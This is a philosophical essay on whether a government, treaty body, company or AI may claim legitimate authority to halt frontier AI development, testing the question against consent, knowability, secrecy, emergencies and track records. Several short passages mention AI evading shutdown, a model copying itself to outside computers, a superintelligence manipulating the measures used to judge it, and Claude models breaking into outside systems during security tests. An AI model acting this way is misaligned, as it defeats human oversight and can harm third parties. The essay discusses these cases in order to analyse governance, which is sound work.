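Hume's reply is less convincing for companies than for people. Founders choose to start a frontier developer, and they choose where to register it, usually after taking legal advice. A developer that chose to register in the United States can hardly deny that it accepted American law, including the power of Congress to change it. But registering there does not mean that it accepted the orders of a rival company, or of a treaty body that the United States never joined.

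Simmons sets conditions for treating silence as consent. Everyone must understand that silence will count, it must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be too severe. Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, gives an example that suggests a further condition. A window washer swings into a boardroom and proposes a time for the next meeting, and none of the directors objects. Their silence does not bind them, because a window washer has no standing to put proposals to the board. A company that told its rivals they would come under its authority unless they objected by Friday would be in much the same position as the window washer.

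The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that where no authority exists yet, anyone may propose one. Developers at a meeting could therefore create a common body by not objecting to it, as long as they could object without fear. They could not object without fear if the chair could also wreck their data centres.

Fear does not always make consent worthless, though. People buy health insurance because they fear illness, and soldiers who promise to lay down their arms in return for safety ought to keep their word. If a developer agrees to a halt because it fears an AI catastrophe, its consent seems perfectly good. Its consent is much more doubtful if it agrees because the halting actor has threatened its servers, although the soldiers' case shows that such consent might still count for something.

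Relying on consent also gives every developer a veto. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a halt, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time. Himma adds that if authority depends entirely on a subject's consent, it ends when she stops consenting. A developer could then withdraw just as it was about to take the lead. Simmons can reply that consent works like a promise, which people may not cancel when keeping it becomes inconvenient. This reply seems right if the developer agreed to stop for a fixed term, but less so if it agreed to an indefinite halt whose terms others could change.

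### Why Raz thinks consent is neither necessary nor sufficient

Raz's critics want a special bond between rulers and ruled, and consent could be that bond. Raz objects that if authority required consent, people could escape a just authority by withholding it, however selfish or irrational their reasons. A developer might refuse to join a halt because it wants to keep training while its rivals pause. Under a strict consent theory, this refusal would exempt the developer from the halt just as a refusal on grounds of conscience would.

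Raz also denies that consent is enough. Himma reports Raz's point that consenting to carry out a violent act does not create a duty to do it. According to Hershovitz, Raz thinks that consent to a political authority generally takes effect only if the authority passes an independent test, which is mostly the normal justification thesis. If a developer signed a contract to obey a private institute that knows less about safety than the developer does and cannot stop anyone else, the signature would not make the institute's orders any more useful. Raz still thinks consent can strengthen an existing duty and express trust in a government.

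Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, argues that the service conception undervalues consent, because consent can create a duty where there was none. An employee has to attend a meeting when her boss tells her to because she accepted the job, not because she already had a duty to be productive. Consent could therefore give a halting actor authority over subjects that may otherwise have no duty to stop, such as a university group that is years behind the frontier. The actor would gain this authority if the group signed an agreement to stop in return for access to a shared computing cluster.

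Simmons also argues, against Raz's side, that even people who have a duty to promote justice can usually choose how to do it. Amnesty International has no right to demand dues from people who never joined, even though their money would help protect human rights. Similarly, a developer might accept a duty to reduce the danger from AI but say it will do so by publishing safety research rather than obeying the halting actor.

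That would be a good answer if the developer's research were a real substitute for stopping. But publishing research does not make up for racing if the danger comes from the developer's own training runs and its rivals will stop only if it does. Simmons's argument is stronger for people further from the danger. A lecturer ordered to stop teaching machine learning could reasonably offer to reduce the risk another way, perhaps by training the actor's inspectors.

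### When it is wrong to refuse

Estlund tries to preserve the importance of consent without giving weight to wrongful refusals. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he points out that consent under duress has no effect, and argues that a refusal can also have no effect if refusing is wrong. In his example, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks the passenger is under her authority anyway, as if he had agreed, because he ought to have. Estlund calls this normative consent.

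Whether a developer's refusal is like the passenger's depends on what it refuses. If a training run has a 25% chance of killing everyone, refusing to stop it is clearly wrong. But a developer could stop the run and still refuse to take orders from the halting actor. This second refusal is wrong only if the actor is fit to give the orders and stopping voluntarily is not enough, perhaps because rivals will stop only if the same inspectors examine everyone. A treaty body that inspected all developers on equal terms might meet both conditions. If the actor is a company that keeps training its own models, its rivals do nothing wrong by holding out for a better inspector, unless the danger is so immediate that there is no time to find one.

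The comparison with the passenger is harder to sustain when a developer disagrees in good faith. The passenger can see the injured people around him, whereas a developer may have studied the evidence carefully and concluded that the risk is 2%. If the evidence supports a much higher figure, the developer may be wrong to refuse but not blameworthy. The developer might still be bound under Estlund's argument, but it is a stretch to treat a considered and sincere refusal as if it were agreement.

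Extending normative consent from duties to permissions would also be alarming. A man may be wrong to refuse to lend his car to a neighbour who needs to get to hospital, but if she takes it anyway, her justification has to be the emergency, because he has not consented. Likewise, a developer's wrongful refusal might leave it with a duty to obey the order, but it does not give soldiers permission to enter the building.

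A sceptic might doubt that normative consent adds anything to Raz's account. Hume thought appeals to tacit consent were unnecessary because the public benefit of government was what gave people a duty to obey. Similarly, if refusing an authority is wrong because the authority would prevent a catastrophe, then preventing the catastrophe seems to explain the duty without consent. But Estlund's approach has the advantage of requiring us to consider an actor's character and terms when deciding whether refusing it would be wrong, whereas the normal justification thesis concerns only how well people would do by following it.

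### Who is entitled to give the order

In Darwall's example, a financial adviser could make her client richer if he followed her instructions, but she has no standing to demand that he do so. Star and Delmas (2011) explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that this example reflects Darwall's general view that facts about how much better people would do by obeying someone cannot give that person standing, unless those facts already involve one person being accountable to another.

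In Darwall's example, a man is standing on someone's foot. The victim can demand that he move, and so can a bystander, as a member of the moral community. This helps a halting actor, because if a training run endangers everyone, anyone can demand that the developer stop, including a private citizen or a rival company. But the demand only holds the developer to a duty it already has. The bystander may tell the man to get off the foot, but may not forbid everyone in the room to wear boots. Similarly, a rival can demand that a developer not endanger people, but it needs a further entitlement to limit all training to 10²⁴ operations.

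Darwall thinks an actor can claim more authority than everyone else only if nobody could reasonably reject that claim. Developers could reasonably reject a rival's claim to set limits for them that it does not apply to itself. They would have less reason to reject the authority of a body that applied the same limits to everyone and heard appeals.

Raz replies that people can have a duty to do what an authority says without owing that duty to the authority. A developer that secretly broke a justified halt would mainly wrong the people it endangered and the rivals that stopped because they trusted it to stop too. It would not necessarily wrong the officials who wrote the order. Star and Delmas side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism. Raz's reply seems good enough for deciding whether to stop, because the people at risk have a strong complaint against a developer that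 races, whether or not a treaty body's secretariat has one too.

The reply is less satisfactory when the actor wants to punish developers. Himma points out that if someone else's child steals from you, the child has wronged you, but it is normally for her parents to punish her. He says this is because the child owes her parents a duty to obey them. If he is right, a halting actor cannot fine or imprison developers merely because they ought to have followed its orders. A treaty body could rely on its members to pass laws and let their own courts impose the penalties. A company that halted its rivals would have no comparable basis for a right to punish them.

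Himma also doubts that being right about what people should do gives anyone the power to create duties. He imagines a person who is never wrong about morality and always tells others to do what it requires. The others ought to do what this person says, but only because they already had a duty to do it. Himma thinks that even when a rule settles which side of the road to drive on, a driver who breaks it does wrong because other people are relying on it, not because he disobeyed the authority.

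Raz can answer that the authority still made the difference, since people would have relied on the opposite rule if the authority had chosen it. But if Himma is right, developers have little reason to obey an order to halt until they begin to rely on it.

### When obeying helps for the wrong reasons

Raz's reply to Darwall does not fully deal with the case of George, who slows down a Nazi weapons factory by running it badly. George owes the Nazis nothing, but it still seems wrong to say they have any authority over him.

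Some philosophers respond by distinguishing justified from legitimate authority. They think the Nazis have the power to change George's duties, but that their authority is not legitimate because there are compelling moral reasons for them not to have this power. Others think the Nazis have no such power and have only changed George's circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example of this, from Estlund. A dictator's child issues an order, and the dictator's government will respond with violence if nobody carries it out. People have a strong reason to do what the child says, but the child has no authority over them.

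A halting actor could be in the child's position. A company might order a rival to shut down a data centre, knowing that its own government will bomb the building if the rival refuses. The rival's managers should probably shut it down to save the people inside. But that reason comes from the danger of bombing, and it would be just as strong if the company's order were absurd.

Adams's solution is to ask when one person may demand that another defer to her. If you and a friend who is a doctor are hiking far from help and come across some badly injured hikers, Adams thinks your friend has authority over you because the situation meets four conditions. First, you already have a duty to help the hikers, weighty enough to override your right to decide for yourself. Second, you are more likely to fulfil that duty by following her orders than by using your own judgement. Third, she understands and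 accepts the responsibility of giving orders. Fourth, she is trustworthy enough, given how much you could lose by deferring to her.

Under the first condition, the financial adviser has no authority because her client has no duty to become richer. The second is essentially the normal justification thesis. The last two rule out the Nazis, who are not committed to the reasons George has for obeying them.

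If your friend mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, she would fail the fourth condition. Adams thinks you should then treat her instructions as possible sources of information and check them yourself. A company that orders its rivals to stop so that it can get ahead fails the same condition.

An actor that lacks authority can still be a useful guide. Adams gives the example of a government that lacks authority over its citizens because it ignores its responsibilities to them. The citizens may still have to follow its guidelines on storing industrial chemicals, because the guidelines show how to do so safely. Similarly, developers might have to observe an untrustworthy company's limit on the computing power used in training, because the limit is a good guide to what is dangerous. But they could exceed it if they had good evidence that it was too strict, whereas a binding limit would normally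 pre-empt that judgement.

Adams applies the conditions to an institution as a whole, so individual officials need not be especially virtuous. The institution's rules and culture must keep it competent and committed to the right reasons, and it must publicly justify its actions and submit to checks on its power. A new American agency would have to answer to Congress and the courts. But under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, so it is hard to say they have fully accepted responsibility for the force they would use.

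A government could set up an AI system to issue halting orders much as it appoints an official, and the system's authority would then depend on the institution behind it. An AI that halted development on its own initiative would have no such institution, so it would have to understand and accept the responsibility itself. It is unclear how a computer system could answer for a mistaken halt that ruined a company or delayed a cure.

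An actor may be trustworthy enough to give some orders but not others, because the trust it needs depends on how much its subjects could lose. A developer would probably lose little from a week's pause. But if inspectors demanded a copy of its most capable model, a careless or dishonest inspector could let the model leak to a rival or a criminal. Developers might therefore have to obey a new treaty body's order to pause even if they did not yet have enough reason to trust it with their models.

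### How the actor makes its decision

A trustworthy actor with good judgement may still decide in secret, without listening to anyone. Hershovitz thinks this matters for governments but not for other experts. A patient has no reason to mind whether her doctor read all the research or asked a specialist, as long as the treatment is the best available. But when a government makes an important decision in secret, even a good one, it shows citizens too little respect because they have had no chance to contribute to a debate about their own lives.

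Himma illustrates the point with two imaginary countries. In Coercia, officials always require exactly what people have most reason to do, but they consider their subjects an inferior race and never listen to them. In Consentia, citizens elect officials who are no wiser than they are but who take their views seriously. The normal justification thesis seems to make Coercia's government legitimate and to give no support to Consentia's, and Himma thinks both results are wrong.

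The independence condition helps Raz with matters such as marriage and friendship, but not with dangerous chemicals or AI training runs. An AI system that was always right about which runs were dangerous but ignored all objections would be a Coercia for AI developers.

Whether the lack of consent defeats the actor's authority should depend partly on how long it rules. If a disastrous run is due to start this afternoon, developers have good reason to obey a reliable warning without waiting for a hearing. The objection is much stronger if the actor keeps deciding for years what everyone may build. When it has to move quickly, it can reduce the problem by publishing its reasons and hearing objections soon afterwards, as long as it is willing to lift the halt if the objections are good.

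Hershovitz thinks democratic procedures matter mainly because they let people take part in decisions on fair terms, not because they amount to consent. He points out that few people have done anything that one could reasonably interpret as consenting to the powers governments claim. On this view, a developer that argued its case at a fair hearing and lost could not escape an order to halt just by saying that it never agreed. Hershovitz leaves open how far the losing side's duties extend.

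Developers can face a similar challenge. The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what authority AI laboratories have to act as they do. Nobody elected them, and most of the people whose lives their systems may change have had no say in what they build. If a halt needs everyone's consent, one can ask why the race to develop AI doesn't need it too.

A halting actor gives developers orders, whereas a laboratory that trains a model does not order the public to do anything. The laboratory therefore doesn't need practical authority over the public, but it does need to justify exposing people to a serious risk of death, just as a factory needs to justify poisoning its neighbours' water. In medicine, that justification normally includes the patient's consent. A developer that insists nobody may stop it without its consent should explain why it may endanger billions of people who have not agreed to the risk.

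Even a follower of Locke could therefore accept some interference with developers. Someone who takes a drunk driver's car keys does not need his consent, and does not claim that he must obey her in future. Lazar's question also gives the public a good reason to demand a say in what laboratories do, but it does not give a mandate to whoever wants to stop them, since a self-appointed private group has not been elected either.

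### What polls can and cannot establish

A halting actor might say that it already has a public mandate, because polls have found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. These polls weaken any claim by developers that they are moving at the speed the public wants, and they give legislators a reason to consider the question. They also suggest that many people would accept the drawbacks of slower development, which could make a halt easier to enforce.

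Approval is different from consent, though, because people who consent to an authority knowingly do something that gives them new duties. A woman who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast does not knowingly take on a duty to obey a treaty body. Her answer does not meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent either, since nobody told her that it would count as agreement. Even if she had consented, her consent could have bound only her, not a developer or people in India or China.

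People who think AI is developing "too fast" also don't necessarily want development to stop. Amodei wants the frontier to slow down but calls a pause undesirable. If 60% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and a quarter of them wanted a halt, only 15% of all adults would support one. People who want a halt may also disagree about who should order it. Someone who would welcome an act of Congress might strongly object if a company disabled its rivals' data centres.

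A referendum could produce the same percentages as a poll and still carry much more weight. Every adult citizen could vote, both sides would have time to campaign, and everyone would know in advance what effect the result would have. On Hershovitz's view, it could help to bind even people who voted against it and so never consented. An actor that believes polls show support for a halt can therefore ask a legislature or the voters to authorise one, but if they refuse, it cannot treat the polls as its mandate.

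## What subjects must be able to know before they are bound

A halting actor could judge danger well and sincerely try to serve its subjects' reasons. Raz holds that it still has no authority over the developers it orders to stop if they have no way of finding this out. He writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable", in a passage that Kirby examines closely.

### Why an authority must be knowable

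Raz's argument starts from the purpose of authority, which is to help people act better on their reasons. They get this help reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what it has ordered. Without such beliefs, they do not reliably get the help that would make an authority legitimate, so that authority does not bind them.

Suppose a developer deciding alone would get 75 of 100 safety questions right. Ten bodies offer to decide for it, one of which would get 90 right and the other nine only 60 each. If the developer can identify the best body, it should follow that body. If it has to choose at random, it can expect to get 63 right, so it should keep deciding for itself. The best body therefore has authority over the developer only when the developer can identify it, even though it is equally competent in both cases.

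Subjects must also be able to find out what the authority has ordered. A treaty body might refuse to say which capabilities it forbids because it fears that developers would build systems just short of the limit. The secret limit would then not bind anyone, even developers who trusted the body completely.

For Raz, an authority is knowable if a reasonable inquiry would reveal that it is legitimate, even if its subjects have not made that inquiry. Placani explains that the more important the improvement in people's conduct would be, the more extensive the inquiry should be. A yacht club's rule about inflatable toys warrants little investigation, but a frontier developer that hears its next training run may kill everyone should be willing to spend months and a good deal of money finding out whether the source is reliable. It cannot escape an authority by making a cursory check and declaring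 itself unconvinced. But the developer has no duty to obey if even a thorough inquiry would not reveal the case for the actor's legitimacy.

When the case for an order rests on coordination, subjects must also be able to find out that their rivals are likely to comply. If inspectors conceal who has stopped, they withhold the evidence that would give the others a duty to stop.

### Secrecy and haste

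A company that plans to disable its rivals' chips depends on surprise, so it has to hide its preparations. The rivals therefore cannot investigate whether the company has good judgement or trustworthy motives. If it then disables their chips and orders them not to rebuild, the order has no authority over them yet, even if the company is as wise as it thinks.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory, on which the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. In Lazar's example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 special litter constables at random, tells only those chosen and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. You cannot verify that she is a constable, and Lazar doubts that she has given you any reason to obey. The town tried to give her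 authority and failed. Governments that secretly authorised a team to halt AI development might fail in the same way.

Not all secrecy has this effect. A police force can keep the date of a raid secret while everyone knows what powers it has and which courts supervise it. Similarly, a treaty body could conceal how it detects hidden computing clusters, as long as developers could examine its mandate, past decisions and appeals procedure.

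Acting quickly causes trouble mainly when the actor is new. Suppose an unknown organisation tells a developer to stop all training by noon. The developer cannot investigate in time, so it has no duty to obey, but it may still have good reason to pause. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the warning is sound, and that in that case continuing for three days would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, then with a catastrophe counting as a loss of 300, its expected loss from continuing is

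0.05 × 0.10 × 300 = 1.5.

The developer should pause if a three-day delay would cost less than that. But it would be treating the order as a warning to weigh against its other reasons, so it could resume training as soon as it had good evidence that the warning was false.

### Kirby's dilemma

Kirby asks whether an authority can bind people who do not believe it is legitimate. Raz's 2006 article suggests that it cannot. He writes there that obedience preserves a person's self-reliance because her own judgement leads her to recognise the authority. In 1979 he went further and claimed that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgement of what ought to be done, all things considered.

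Kirby points out that people can reliably do the right thing without any such belief, for example because they fear punishment. The belief matters only if authority is a tool that people use on their own judgement to act better. On that reading, a laboratory that thinks a treaty body exaggerates the danger has no duty to obey it. This gives the laboratory something close to the veto that Raz wanted to deny people who withhold consent. Kirby notes that if authority requires this belief, recognising an authority hardly differs from consenting to it. A laboratory could even escape its duty by persuading itself to doubt the treaty body.

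Elsewhere Raz writes as if subjects' beliefs did not matter. In an essay on consent, he imagines a government telling people to follow its laws "whether or not you agree with them". On that view, the sceptical laboratory would be bound. But it would then have to act against its judgement about whom to follow, as well as its judgement about the training run. Raz could no longer say that obedience preserves the laboratory's self-reliance, which was an important part of his answer to Wolff.

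Kirby criticises Raz's defence of governments that promote a particular view of what makes life good. Such governments have to claim authority over people who reject that view. An actor that halts AI development based on a disputed estimate of risk faces much the same problem, and Kirby considers several ways of avoiding it.

Raz could require only that subjects would come to believe in the authority if they inquired. That condition would bind a laboratory even if it refused to look at the evidence. Kirby objects that long inquiry into questions such as abortion and animal rights has only entrenched people's disagreements. If inquiry did produce agreement, governments could justify themselves by reasons that everyone would accept, and they would not need Raz's theory to act on disputed reasons.

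Raz could instead ask what a person with normal abilities would conclude. But if "normal" means average, a sound authority could lose its legitimacy because most people were mistaken. If "normal" means able to recognise the truth, the requirement adds almost nothing to Raz's other tests, since perhaps no actual subject has that ability.

Raz also says that people are capable "in principle" of understanding a sound justification. Kirby imagines that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory of justice is true, but that John Rawls investigates it thoroughly and remains unconvinced. Saying that Rawls could have accepted the theory in principle seems to mean only that he would have accepted it if he had been someone else. By that standard, Kirby's dog could accept the theory too, since the dog would accept it if he were a libertarian philosopher.

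The remaining possibility is that governments have authority only over people who believe in it, but may also coerce people who do not. Kirby finds some support for this in Raz's 1986 book. The drawback is that governments could restrain unbelievers but not punish them for breaking laws that never bound them. A treaty body might be justified in locking a sceptical laboratory's data centre, but it could not fine the laboratory for disobedience. Oddly, only the developers who most doubted the danger would be safe from punishment.

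Kirby thinks Raz must choose, and suggests that he could drop the requirement of belief on the grounds that judgement is valuable mainly because it helps people act rightly. For a halt, it seems better to keep the requirement but make it depend on what an honest and competent inquiry would show. Competence could mean being generally good at judging experts and regulators, which doesn't depend on majority opinion or assume the right answer about this actor. A laboratory can also find an actor more reliable than itself without agreeing with the actor's estimate of the risk, just as a patient can trust a doctor whose diagnosis surprises her.

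This version would bind a laboratory that refused to investigate or reasoned carelessly, but not one that had good grounds for doubt after a thorough inquiry, even if the actor was right. Quite a few sceptical developers may therefore not be bound, since forecasters who spent dozens of hours debating AI risk still disagreed widely.

### Placani's three obstacles

Placani doubts that subjects can know that an authority is legitimate even if they investigate. One obstacle Placani identifies is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to act as if it were true. A scientist may base research on a theory without believing it, and someone may believe that a tall ladder is stable but refuse to climb it until she has checked. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis supports only acceptance. It shows that people would do better by treating an actor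 as legitimate, which gives them a reason to obey but not a reason to believe that the actor is legitimate.

This seems to prove less than Placani thinks. On Raz's theory, passing his tests is most of what makes an actor legitimate, so evidence that an actor passes them is also evidence that it is legitimate. An engineer who shows that a bridge will carry the traffic has shown that it is safe, not merely that drivers may act as if it were. Placani can reply that Raz does not think passing his tests is always enough for legitimacy. If a halting actor also needs standing, for instance, a developer could know that it would do better by obeying and still not know whether this actor may give the order.

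A laboratory that pauses as a precaution may be acting as if the treaty body were legitimate while the laboratory investigates, so the body can't cite the pause as proof that the laboratory recognises its authority. Mistakenly believing that a body has authority doesn't give it any. Placani holds that a false belief can explain what someone did, and may excuse it, but generally cannot justify it. If a developer shuts down a hospital's software because a convincing impostor told it to, people might forgive the developer, but it had no duty to obey.

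People may also be unable to compare the value of acting rightly with the value of deciding for themselves, which can leave it undetermined whether an order binds them. Placani adds that in such cases they cannot know that the order binds them, so it fails the knowability condition as well as the independence condition. A researcher might face this problem if a treaty body banned publication of her life's work to reduce a danger by a small and uncertain amount.

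Placani's remaining obstacle is that Raz never fully explains "right reason", which an authority is supposed to help people conform to. People with different values will disagree about whether an authority has succeeded. If a ten-year halt reduces the risk of extinction but delays a cure for cancer, someone who gives great weight to future generations may call it a success, while someone who counts only people now alive may call it a failure.

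Developers also can't always see the reasons behind a rule. They can't tell from a limit of 10²⁴ operations whether the people who set it considered the patients who would have to wait for cures, or how much weight they gave them. A halting actor could solve much of this problem by publishing the reasons it considered and roughly how it weighed them. Developers might still reject its weighting, but they would know what judgment they were being asked to defer to.

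Placani also cites an objection that Raz's theory seems to require people to keep checking whether an authority improves their conduct, while pre-emption keeps them from using the reasons they would need for that check. This conflict is less serious than it looks, since people may still think about those reasons. A laboratory could obey an order to halt while its staff studied whether the order was right, then use their findings when it next reviewed the treaty body's record.

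Rabanos (2022), in *Autoridad, condición de justificación normal y test de legitimidad*, questions whether there is any sure way to verify that an authority satisfies the normal justification thesis. There may be no sure way to verify it for an actor that halts dangerous AI development, but Raz asks only for what a reasonable inquiry would reveal, which usually falls short of certainty. People rely on their doctors and drug regulators without being certain.

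### Who must be able to know, and when

Lazar thinks any reasonably competent member of a political community should be able to determine whether those who govern it have proper authority. Officials don't have to explain every decision to everyone, but they must be able to explain their decisions when people ask. Lazar thinks they owe these explanations mainly to the community as a whole. Raz's condition is more demanding in one respect, because each subject must be able to know that the authority is legitimate over her.

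Developers subject to a halt need the most detailed evidence, because they give up the most and have experts who can examine it. Governments bound by a treaty need evidence too, and they can use their own scientists and intelligence agencies. Members of the public can rely largely on other people's testimony, which Raz allows. A shopkeeper who must not help anyone evade the halt doesn't need to understand machine learning, but she does need sources she has reason to trust. Newspapers that merely repeat the halting actor's press releases don't give her any evidence beyond the actor's own word.

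Some of the evidence for a halt may be too dangerous to publish, for example if it shows how an AI system could evade a shutdown. Lazar considers a similar problem with military AI. The armed forces should not explain their decisions to the enemy, but they should explain them to the public's elected representatives in a secure setting. A national halting agency could do the same, and a developer that trusted the legislature's oversight committee could rely on the committee's report.

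This solution works less well across borders. A halting actor that gives orders to foreign developers claims that they have a duty to obey, so it owes them a demonstration of its authority. An army owes enemy soldiers no such demonstration because it does not claim that they have a duty to obey it. If the halting actor shows its evidence only to a committee of the US Congress, a laboratory in Beijing will have little reason to trust the committee's conclusion. The order might then bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones, and the American laboratories could lose much of their reason to stop. The actor would do better to show the evidence to scientists chosen by both governments.

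Subjects must be able to know all this by the time they have to obey. They must also be able to tell whether the authority is still legitimate. Lazar notes that publicity lets people check that nobody has withdrawn an official's authorisation. A treaty body, for example, might deserve developers' trust when it begins work but no longer deserve it five years later, after a government has replaced its best scientists with loyalists.

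### Whether success would prove the actor right

An actor that halts AI development in secret cannot easily defend itself by saying that events will prove it right, because a prevented catastrophe leaves little trace. Lazar describes a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that he will reoffend. Nobody can then check the prediction, because the defendant never has the chance to prove it right or wrong. Likewise, nobody can check a prediction that a training run would be dangerous if the run never takes place.

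Suppose there is a 5% chance that a project would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and that a halt would prevent 90% of such catastrophes. An actor halts the project and nothing happens. The chance that the project was dangerous is now

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.995,

or about 4.5%. The peaceful outcome therefore makes it slightly less likely that the danger was real, because a dangerous project would sometimes have caused a catastrophe despite the halt.

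There may be better evidence if the actor halts a project after the system has been built. Inspectors might find that a finished model had been trying to copy itself to outside computers, much as police who foil a bombing may find the bomb. But if the actor stops every project before training begins, there is no model to examine and no group of unregulated developers for comparison. The problem is worse if the actor is a superintelligent AI. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, such a system could change the world so much that people could hardly tell what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and influence the measures they used to judge it.

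Even good evidence might come too late to show that a developer had a duty to obey an order. Suppose a developer ignores an order on Tuesday, and on Friday the actor reveals convincing evidence of danger. If a reasonable inquiry on Tuesday would have found that evidence, the developer may well have had a duty to stop. But if the evidence was hidden in the actor's files, the developer had no duty to defer to the actor, although it may have had other reasons to be careful. A success that people can verify afterwards can still help the actor gain authority over later decisions, because developers can examine it before the next order.

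### Emergencies and "special circumstances"

Raz says that, "special circumstances apart", people can follow an authority reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority. A defender of secret or sudden halts might appeal to the qualification "special circumstances apart", but Kirby notes that Raz never explains precisely what the phrase means.

The phrase seems to allow for people who reliably follow a good authority without any view of its legitimacy, as sailors might if they have always obeyed a competent harbour master out of habit. But in an emergency caused by AI, developers might receive conflicting orders from governments, companies and impostors, with no settled habit to guide them, so they would be less likely than usual to follow the right one by default.

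A broader reading of the exception, under which subjects need not be able to know who has authority when there is no time to check, would be open to abuse because dishonest actors can declare emergencies as easily as honest ones. Emergency powers also tend to outlast their purpose. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's argument that they increasingly became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. The ordinary condition is also harder to meet when time is short, since people can learn less in an hour than in a month and fewer actors will be knowable to them.

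To be both fast and knowable, an authority must be established before the emergency. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in a crisis, but the office had a six-month limit and its holder was supposed to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, whom the Senate appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Romans already knew what kind of office he held when the crisis began. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly lets the director-general change training limits immediately, for up to thirty days. Years in advance, developers could examine that power and the people likely to use it. When an order came, they would only have to confirm that it was genuine and within the director-general's powers.

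## What evidence could be gathered before the halt

A developer that wants to know whether a halting actor has authority over it should look into three things before any order arrives. The actor must be able to tell dangerous projects from safe ones. It must be able to stop everyone it says it will stop, since a partial halt may leave developers who obey worse off. It must also be willing to give up its power once the danger has passed. Each condition needs its own evidence because an actor may meet one and fail another. For example, a panel of excellent scientists might have no way of stopping anyone, and a government that could close every data centre in the country might never let them reopen.

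| What the actor must show | What could count as evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about danger | Published rules for acting, decisions on practice cases, outside assessments, safety cases | Practice cases may not resemble the real one |
| Ability to carry out the halt | Drills, surprise inspections, smaller orders that developers obeyed | Developers may obey small orders and resist a large one |
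| Restraint afterwards | Orders it lifted on time, people outside who can remove it | The actor may become too strong to remove |

Published rules are the easiest evidence to gather. Suppose a treaty body announces in March which test results would lead it to stop a training run, and in June it stops a run with those results. Developers can then see that it followed its rules. If it had said only that it would act on "unacceptable risk", developers could not show that any decision broke its rules.

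Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in only seven. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The last omission matters most here, because nobody can check an actor's restraint if it has never said what would end a halt.

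Practice cases would test the actor's judgement more directly. The actor could examine the records of fifty past projects without knowing how they turned out, and say which it would have stopped. If it would have stopped nearly all of them, including many that did no harm, it is too quick to act. But none of those projects will have caused the kind of catastrophe the actor exists to prevent, so the exercise would test only how well it recognises lesser failures.

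A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs write them for their regulators. A halting actor could require them from developers and also write one about itself, arguing that its halt would affect only the intended projects and leave hospitals' software running. Critics could then identify any step that fails. Whoever writes a safety case usually wants a particular conclusion, so outsiders need to review both the argument and the evidence behind it.

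People who have the means to stop something may not use it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. Officials with the legal power to close data centres might also hesitate, so a halting actor should practise. For example, the United States and China could each hide a few small computing clusters and count how many a treaty body's inspectors found.

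### Learning from smaller orders

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a small halt that developers can study. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do comparable things. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages, and by 1 July, nineteen days after the order, the public model was available worldwide again.

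The episode shows that the government could act quickly. It is also some evidence of restraint, because the restrictions ended after the company fixed the fault. It is much weaker evidence about the government's judgement, because the order remains unpublished and outsiders cannot compare the government's reasons with what Anthropic found. An independent review soon afterwards would have made the order much more useful as evidence, whichever side the reviewers favoured.

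A treaty body could collect this evidence by introducing its powers gradually. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement in stages. An early stage might require only that countries declare their chips and admit inspectors, who would also interview researchers, monitor power consumption and hear from whistleblowers. If the body did this competently and kept the secrets it learned, developers would have more reason to obey when it ordered a halt. It should also have to lift some restrictions before then, because otherwise nobody will have seen it give up any control.

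### How little a track record can prove

Suppose developers will accept an actor only if they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. An actor that failed exactly 1% of the time would get through n independent trials without failing with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298,

so the developers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. At one trial a week, that would take nearly six years. If the actor failed once along the way, it would need about 470 trials in all.

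A single successful halt would rule out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. Before its first halt, an actor lacks even that evidence. Drills and smaller orders can provide more trials, but they are useful only to the extent that they resemble the halt.

AI testing shows that a large number of trials can be misleading. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found only four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the model's record on other tasks was a poor guide to how it would act in an unusual situation, and a halt would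 be very unusual.

Developers also have to consider that an actor may behave well in trials just to win trust. A company that wanted to dominate its rivals could carry out 300 small orders scrupulously, then abuse the first one that gave it enough power to make abuse worthwhile. A record of small orders is therefore better evidence of competence than of motives.

### How much a good test adds

A test can be worth more than many trials if fit and unfit actors tend to get different results. Suppose a developer thinks an actor is as likely to be fit as unfit. The actor then passes a test that 95% of fit actors and 30% of unfit ones would pass. The chance that it is fit rises to

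(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%.

If it passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance becomes

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.30²) = 91%.

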